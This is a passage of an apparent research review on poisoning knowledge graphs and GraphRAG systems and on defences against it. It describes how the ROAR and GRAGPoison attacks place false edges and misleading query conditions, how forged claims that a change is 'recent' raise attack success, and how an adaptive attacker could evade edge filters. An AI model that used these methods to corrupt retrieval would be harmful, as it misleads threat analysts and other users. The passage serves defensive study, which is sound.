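The attacks differ in system, budget and measure of success, so the percentages in different rows aren't comparable and don't support a general ranking of the four positions.

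The last hop is the best-supported target for an attacker who wants to force an answer to one question, as it was in the small worked graph. A relation shared by many questions is a better target for an attacker who wants to corrupt them all. In GRAGPoison's Stuxnet example, the shared relation is both a bridge and next to the anchor, so the number of questions that use it may matter more than its position in the query. For deletions, the tests show that cutting edges at the answer often works, but not that it does more damage than cutting them elsewhere.

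An experiment could isolate the effect of an added edge's position. Suppose the question is "What mitigates malware that targets BusyBox?" and the attacker wants the system to give the false answer "reinstall". In one run, the attacker adds a false edge from BusyBox to Worm-3, for which reinstall is a real remedy. In the other, the false edge goes from Mirai to reinstall. Because the question, the wrong answer and the number of false edges are the same, a consistent difference over many such pairs would mostly reflect position. The experimenter would still have to match the two edges for plausibility and check that the system fetches both equally often.

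### Why query embeddings may respond differently

A false edge can affect a RAG system's answer only if the system retrieves it. In *RAG Safety*, at least one injected edge was retrieved for over 90% of attacked questions. GQE and Query2Box have to learn the edge in training, so even one that completes a perfect route may have only a small effect.

Language models are also affected by how a false relation is worded. GRAGPoison adds a claim to its texts that the change happened after a recent date, which makes the false relation look like an update. Without this claim, the attack's average success rate fell by 18 points. A query embedding model can't use such an explanation. It also has no outside knowledge to help it reject an absurd claim, so some edges that a language model would ignore could still affect it.

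Supporting relations may also work differently in GraphRAG and in query embeddings. In GraphRAG, they help the system find the false entity. Their effect in a query embedding is a conjecture, but they would change the entity's position and could keep it from moving towards the anchor. The anchor would then have to move further, which might strengthen an attack like ROAR.

ROAR's false facts also became less effective as the target pattern grew longer. GRAGPoison worked almost as well on three-hop questions as on shorter ones, probably because it can replace a relation at any hop and GraphRAG can follow the changed relation as text.

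The results for exact queries should carry over better to hybrids such as QTO. Deletions would probably do less damage to hybrids than to MST5, though, because a hybrid can try to predict the missing edge instead of returning an empty answer.

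## Filtering facts and training on attacked queries: the defences tested

An attacker who uses ROAR can add false edges to the graph or misleading conditions to the question, and Xi and colleagues tested one defence against each. The first deletes suspicious edges before the system goes into use. The second trains the system on questions that contain misleading conditions.

### Deleting the edges that fit worst

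A false edge often clashes with what the other edges imply about its two entities. In the 2021 paper, Xi and colleagues look for such clashes as follows:

1. They train the system on the whole graph, including any false edges.
2. For each edge, they project the head along the relation and measure the distance to the tail.
3. They delete a fixed percentage of edges, starting with those that have the largest distances.
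4. They train the system again on the remaining edges.

In 2023, Xi and colleagues used the same score and measured what the filter costs on questions without the target pattern. The table gives Hits@5 for the right answer:

| Edges deleted | Vulnerability questions | Diagnosis questions | Freebase questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Worst 10% | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Worst 30% | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

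Raising the share of facts deleted from 10% to 30% lowered Hits@5 for the forced vulnerability by 0.23 when the attacker used only false facts. It also lowered Hits@5 on ordinary vulnerability questions by 0.21, so the defender lost almost as much as the attacker. Without a filter, Hits@5 for the forced vulnerability was 0.55, so it was at most 0.32 with 30% deleted, assuming that deleting the first 10% didn't raise it.

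Some of this reduction may come from deleting so many edges rather than from catching false ones. A system that has lost 30% of its graph probably gets worse at returning any particular answer, including the attacker's. Deleting 30% of edges at random would show how large this effect is, but Xi and colleagues don't report such a test. The filter was less effective against the combined attack, because the misleading conditions made up for the lost false facts.

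In 2021 the researchers had stopped at 10% and found that the filter weakened the attack only slightly. Answers to ordinary questions got a little worse in the threat graph and a little better in the drug graph. The researchers attribute this difference to density, since the average entity had 8.7 edges in the threat graph and 120.8 in the drug graph. The 2023 results at 10% fit this explanation. Hits@5 fell by 0.07 in the threat graph, the sparsest of the three, compared with 0.03 for diagnoses and 0.04 for Freebase.

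### 100 false edges among 996,000

Most of the cost comes from how rare false edges are. Suppose the threat graph's 996,000 edges include 100 false ones, and the filter catches all of them:

| Share deleted | Edges deleted | True edges among them | False share of deleted edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 996 | 896 | 10% |
| 1% | 9,960 | 9,860 | 1% |
| 10% | 99,600 | 99,500 | 0.1% |
| 30% | 298,800 | 298,700 | 0.03% |

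Removing 10% of the edges discards, at best, 995 true edges for every false one. A score no better than chance would remove just as many edges but catch only about 10 of the 100 false ones. Even catching half of them may not be enough, because ROAR's combined attack came close to its best results with only 50 false facts.

Deleting 10% of the edges at random would break 27% of three-edge derivations, yet Hits@5 fell by only 0.07. One reason is that an embedding system can predict many of the missing links. Another is probably that the filter deletes the edges the system had learned least well, which contributed little to its answers.

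A hybrid such as QTO would lose more from filtering because it scores every stored edge 1, even one that fits badly. The filter would remove the badly fitting edges, which QTO's link predictor is unlikely to recover. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### Why true edges fail the test and false ones pass

The filter measures how surprising an edge is, so true edges can score badly. Suppose a worm that has only attacked printers starts to target BusyBox. In the one-dimensional example used for ROAR, BusyBox is at 2 and target-by adds 3, so malware that targets BusyBox should be near 5. If the worm is at 9, the true edge misses by 4 units and scores worse than many false ones. True edges to new malware can also score badly, because the training data has few edges from which to learn its position. And if 200 pieces of malware target the same product, a single point can't lie close to all of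 them, so some of those true edges score badly too.

ROAR's false edges, meanwhile, tend to score well, because the attacker selects them with the same distance measure. The attacker computes it with the anchor already at its intended position, so an edge's score under the filter depends on how far training really moves the anchor. Take the false edge from BusyBox to Worm-4, at 6.8, and the true edge to Mirai, at 5:

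| Where BusyBox ends up | Distance for the false edge | Distance for the true edge | Does the forced answer win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0 | no |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1 | no |
| 4 | 0.2 | 2 | yes |

The filter catches the false edge most easily when BusyBox's embedding hasn't moved, which means the attack has failed. Once the attack works, the true edge looks wrong instead. In a real system, many true edges hold an anchor's embedding in place, which may be why the filter still had some effect in the tests.

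An attacker who expects a filter could train their surrogate system on the altered graph, run the filter themselves and replace every false edge it deletes. Xi and colleagues didn't test such an attacker, but they point out that defences in other areas of machine learning often fail against attackers who adapt to them.

### Training on attacked questions

For each training question, Xi and colleagues generate an attacked version with ROAR and add it to the training set with the original answer. For example, they take the question about malware that targets BusyBox and launches PDoS attacks, add the condition that the malware also launches RCE attacks, and keep firmware-restore as the answer. From many such pairs, the system can learn to give less weight to a condition that doesn't fit the others.

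Xi and colleagues found in 2023 that training on attacked queries weakened forced-answer attacks, especially when the training queries contained more misleading conditions than the attacker used. It did much less against degradation attacks. They explain that these attacks have more ways to succeed because any wrong answer will do.

The 2021 tests had shown the opposite, with the largest gains against degradation attacks. In those tests, Xi and colleagues generated the training questions with the degradation version of ROAR, so the system may mainly have learned to resist the kind of attack it was trained on. The 2023 paper doesn't specify the version used, so this explanation is hard to check.

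In 2021, the training also made answers less accurate. NDCG@5, which gives more credit the higher the right answers rank within the top five, fell by more than 0.19 for threat questions. For drug questions, the share with the right relation in first place fell by more than 0.11. A likely reason is that most extra conditions in real questions are true and useful, so a system that learns to discount them loses information.

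Training can't fix some attacked questions. If other malware really does target BusyBox and launch both PDoS and RCE attacks, an analyst investigating it will ask exactly the same question as an analyst whom the attacker has misled, even though the two need different answers.

This training cannot address false facts when the question itself is unaltered. "What mitigates malware that targets BusyBox?" contains no odd condition for the model to discount, and the damage is in the embedding of BusyBox. The defender also samples the training questions and answers from the altered graph, so if a false edge completes a route to a wrong answer, training may present that answer as correct.

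### Both defences together

In 2021, Xi and colleagues also combined this training with a filter that deleted only 1% of edges. They report changes without stating clearly what they compare them with. If the figures are reductions in the attack's effect, which seems the most natural reading, the results for drug-disease questions were:

| Aim | Method | Effect without defences | Reduction with both defences |
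|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | False facts | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Forced answer | Misleading conditions | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Forced answer | Combined | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Degradation | False facts | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Degradation | Misleading conditions | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Degradation | Combined | 0.65 | 0.30 |

On this reading, the defences removed a fifth of the effect of false facts in the forced-answer attack and about half of the effect of misleading conditions. Scores rose by 0.04 on ordinary drug questions and fell by 0.02 on ordinary vulnerability questions. That fall is far smaller than the 0.19 for training alone, though the larger figure may come from training with more misleading conditions per question.

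### Random errors in the graph

More recent work tests systems on noisy graphs, where errors fall at random. Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Worry About Quality*, developed CS-RAG, a system that answers multi-hop questions from documents and a graph that a language model has extracted from them. They altered the graph in five ways:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Vaguer relation | *Apollo 13* is "associated with" an award instead of "nominated for" it |
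| Wrong entity | Marie Curie's birthplace changes from Warsaw to Paris |
| Reversed meaning | Mary Shelley becomes the child of Percy Florence Shelley, not his mother |
| Missing edge | The link from *The Old Man and the Sea* to Ernest Hemingway disappears |
| Missing detail | An Academy Award loses its year |

Each edge had a 10% to 50% chance of such an error, either throughout the graph or only within two hops of the entities in the question. CS-RAG's F1 stayed nearly level at every error rate. The F1 scores of four other systems fell, generally faster when the errors were close to the question's entities.

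At each hop, CS-RAG fetches the edges next to a known entity, keeps those whose relation suits the question and turns their scores into probabilities. It then computes the effective number of candidates, which is one divided by the sum of the squared probabilities. Two equally likely candidates give 2, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.22. If the number is low enough (at most 1.5 on the MuSiQue questions), the candidates become starting points for the next hop. Otherwise, CS-RAG stops following the graph for that condition and searches the documents.

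This check probably wouldn't stop a well-chosen false edge, because it tests whether one candidate stands out, and an attacker can write a false claim that does. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong candidate with a concentrated score can pass.

The bigger difference from an attack is that Ma and colleagues put errors into the graph but left the source passages correct, and the model that writes the answer reads those passages. An edge with the wrong birthplace may still lead to the sentence with the right one. When an attacker adds a false edge through a forged report, the edge leads back to that report. The results therefore show that CS-RAG tolerates extraction mistakes, but they don't show that it tolerates false sources.

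### Filtering what the system retrieves

A system can also filter the paths it has retrieved for a question, without changing the graph. *Empowering GraphRAG with Knowledge Filtering and Integration* (Guo, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) presents GraphRAG-FI, a method that does this in two stages. The first stage keeps the 40 to 50 paths that receive the most attention in the language model. In the second, a language model judges which of these are most useful, and the prompt lists them first as high-priority paths.

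Without added noise, this filter raised F1 for all three systems that Guo and colleagues tested. SubgraphRAG gained about 4 points on both WebQSP and CWQ. Simpler filters hurt performance. For example, keeping paths by PageRank lowered SubgraphRAG's F1 on WebQSP from 64.65 to 50.65.

For a noise test, Guo and colleagues had GPT write 30 irrelevant or incorrect paths and added them to what RoG had retrieved. They conclude that the filter reduces the damage from noise, because F1 was higher with it than without it. But the filter also helps when there is no noise, so the fairer comparison is how much F1 each version loses:

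| System | WebQSP: no noise | Noise | Loss | CWQ: no noise | Noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70.75 | 68.81 | 1.94 | 54.95 | 53.72 | 1.23 |
| RoG with filter | 73.41 | 73.01 | 0.40 | 57.25 | 55.67 | 1.58 |

The filter absorbed most of the damage on WebQSP but none of it on CWQ, which has the longer questions.

The noise was also mild, because nobody had chosen the 30 paths to cause wrong answers. The attacker in *RAG Safety* adds a few edges for that purpose. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, changing less than 0.05% of the text cut a GraphRAG system's accuracy from 95% to 50%. A system's score under random noise is therefore a poor guide to its score under attack.

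Edges chosen by an attacker may also get through a relevance filter more easily than random ones. "Brickerbot, mitigate-by, credential-reset" is directly relevant to a question about Brickerbot, so the first stage would probably keep it. The second stage might then label it high-priority, unless the language model has learned enough about Brickerbot to rate it lower.

### Checking where important edges come from

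None of these filters checks who supplied an edge. *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (2018) proposed using a reputation engine to check the credibility of threat information before it enters a graph. *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023) describes a later method that attaches a source record to every entity in a threat graph. The record includes the web address, publisher, author, country, creation date and a provenance score. This appears to be the 2021 method of Mitra and colleagues, which *CLIProv* (2025) describes as computing quality scores for entities and relations.

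Neither description includes test results, so it is unclear how well such scores separate false reports from true ones. Trust scores did weaken GRAGPoison, but the experimenters already knew which sources should get low scores.

A defender can't check a million edges by hand. As the count in the small worked graph showed, a false edge after an intersection can affect far more questions than one before it, so checking the sources of remedies first should protect more answers for the same effort.

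Nobody appears to have tested this proposal, and it suits exact queries and hybrids better than embeddings. ROAR's false edges can shift BusyBox's embedding without lying on any route to the answer the attacker wants, so a ranking based on routes could rank them low.

### Requiring paths to agree

Another proposal is to accept an answer only if at least two routes that share no edge lead to it. In the small graph, an attacker who wants "patch" returned as a remedy for malware that targets BusyBox could add the edge from BusyBox to Worm-1. Under this rule, they would need a second false edge, such as one from Mirai to patch.

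The rule would reject four of the six correct answers to "What mitigates malware that targets X?" across the three products. Only two answers, credential-reset for the camera and for the router, have a second route. In return, the attacker would have to add just one more edge, and ROAR's default budget is 100. Using agreement only to raise an answer's rank would keep the other answers but give less protection.

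Separate routes may not be independent, either. The attacker in *KEPo* links several groups of false claims so that they support one another. A defender would have to check that the routes use different sources as well as different edges, which again depends on good provenance records.

CS-RAG partly tests a related idea. When several conditions concern the same unnamed entity, it keeps only the candidates that satisfy all of them. When Ma and colleagues instead accepted candidates that satisfied any one condition, F1 on HotpotQA fell by 2.4 to 3.3 points, depending on which model had built the graph. The errors in the test were ordinary extraction errors, not deliberate attacks, and the test examined agreement between conditions, not between alternative routes to one answer.

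### Adding branches and distrusting new edges

ROAR became less effective on questions with more branches, so a system could defend itself by asking the analyst for more evidence before it answers. But those results compare different questions. To test the defence, researchers would have to attack the same question before and after adding a true condition. In an exact query, the extra branch would not protect against a false edge on the last hop of an ip question. Asking for more evidence could also conflict with training on attacked questions, which teaches the system to discount the extra conditions this defence relies on.

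Another untested proposal is to trust recent edges less, mainly so that a filter has fewer true edges to delete. Suppose the threat graph gains 5,000 edges in a month, 100 of them false. Deleting the worst-fitting 10% of the new edges removes 500, and if the filter catches every false one, a fifth of the deleted edges are false. When the filter covers the whole graph, one in a thousand deleted edges is false.

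Some attacks exploit systems that treat newer information as better. GRAGPoison was more successful when its text claimed that a change was recent, and the attacker in *KEPo* presents a false claim as the latest stage of a plausible development. But distrusting the newest edges in a threat graph also means distrusting the ones analysts need when they face new malware, and a patient attacker can add false edges months before they matter.
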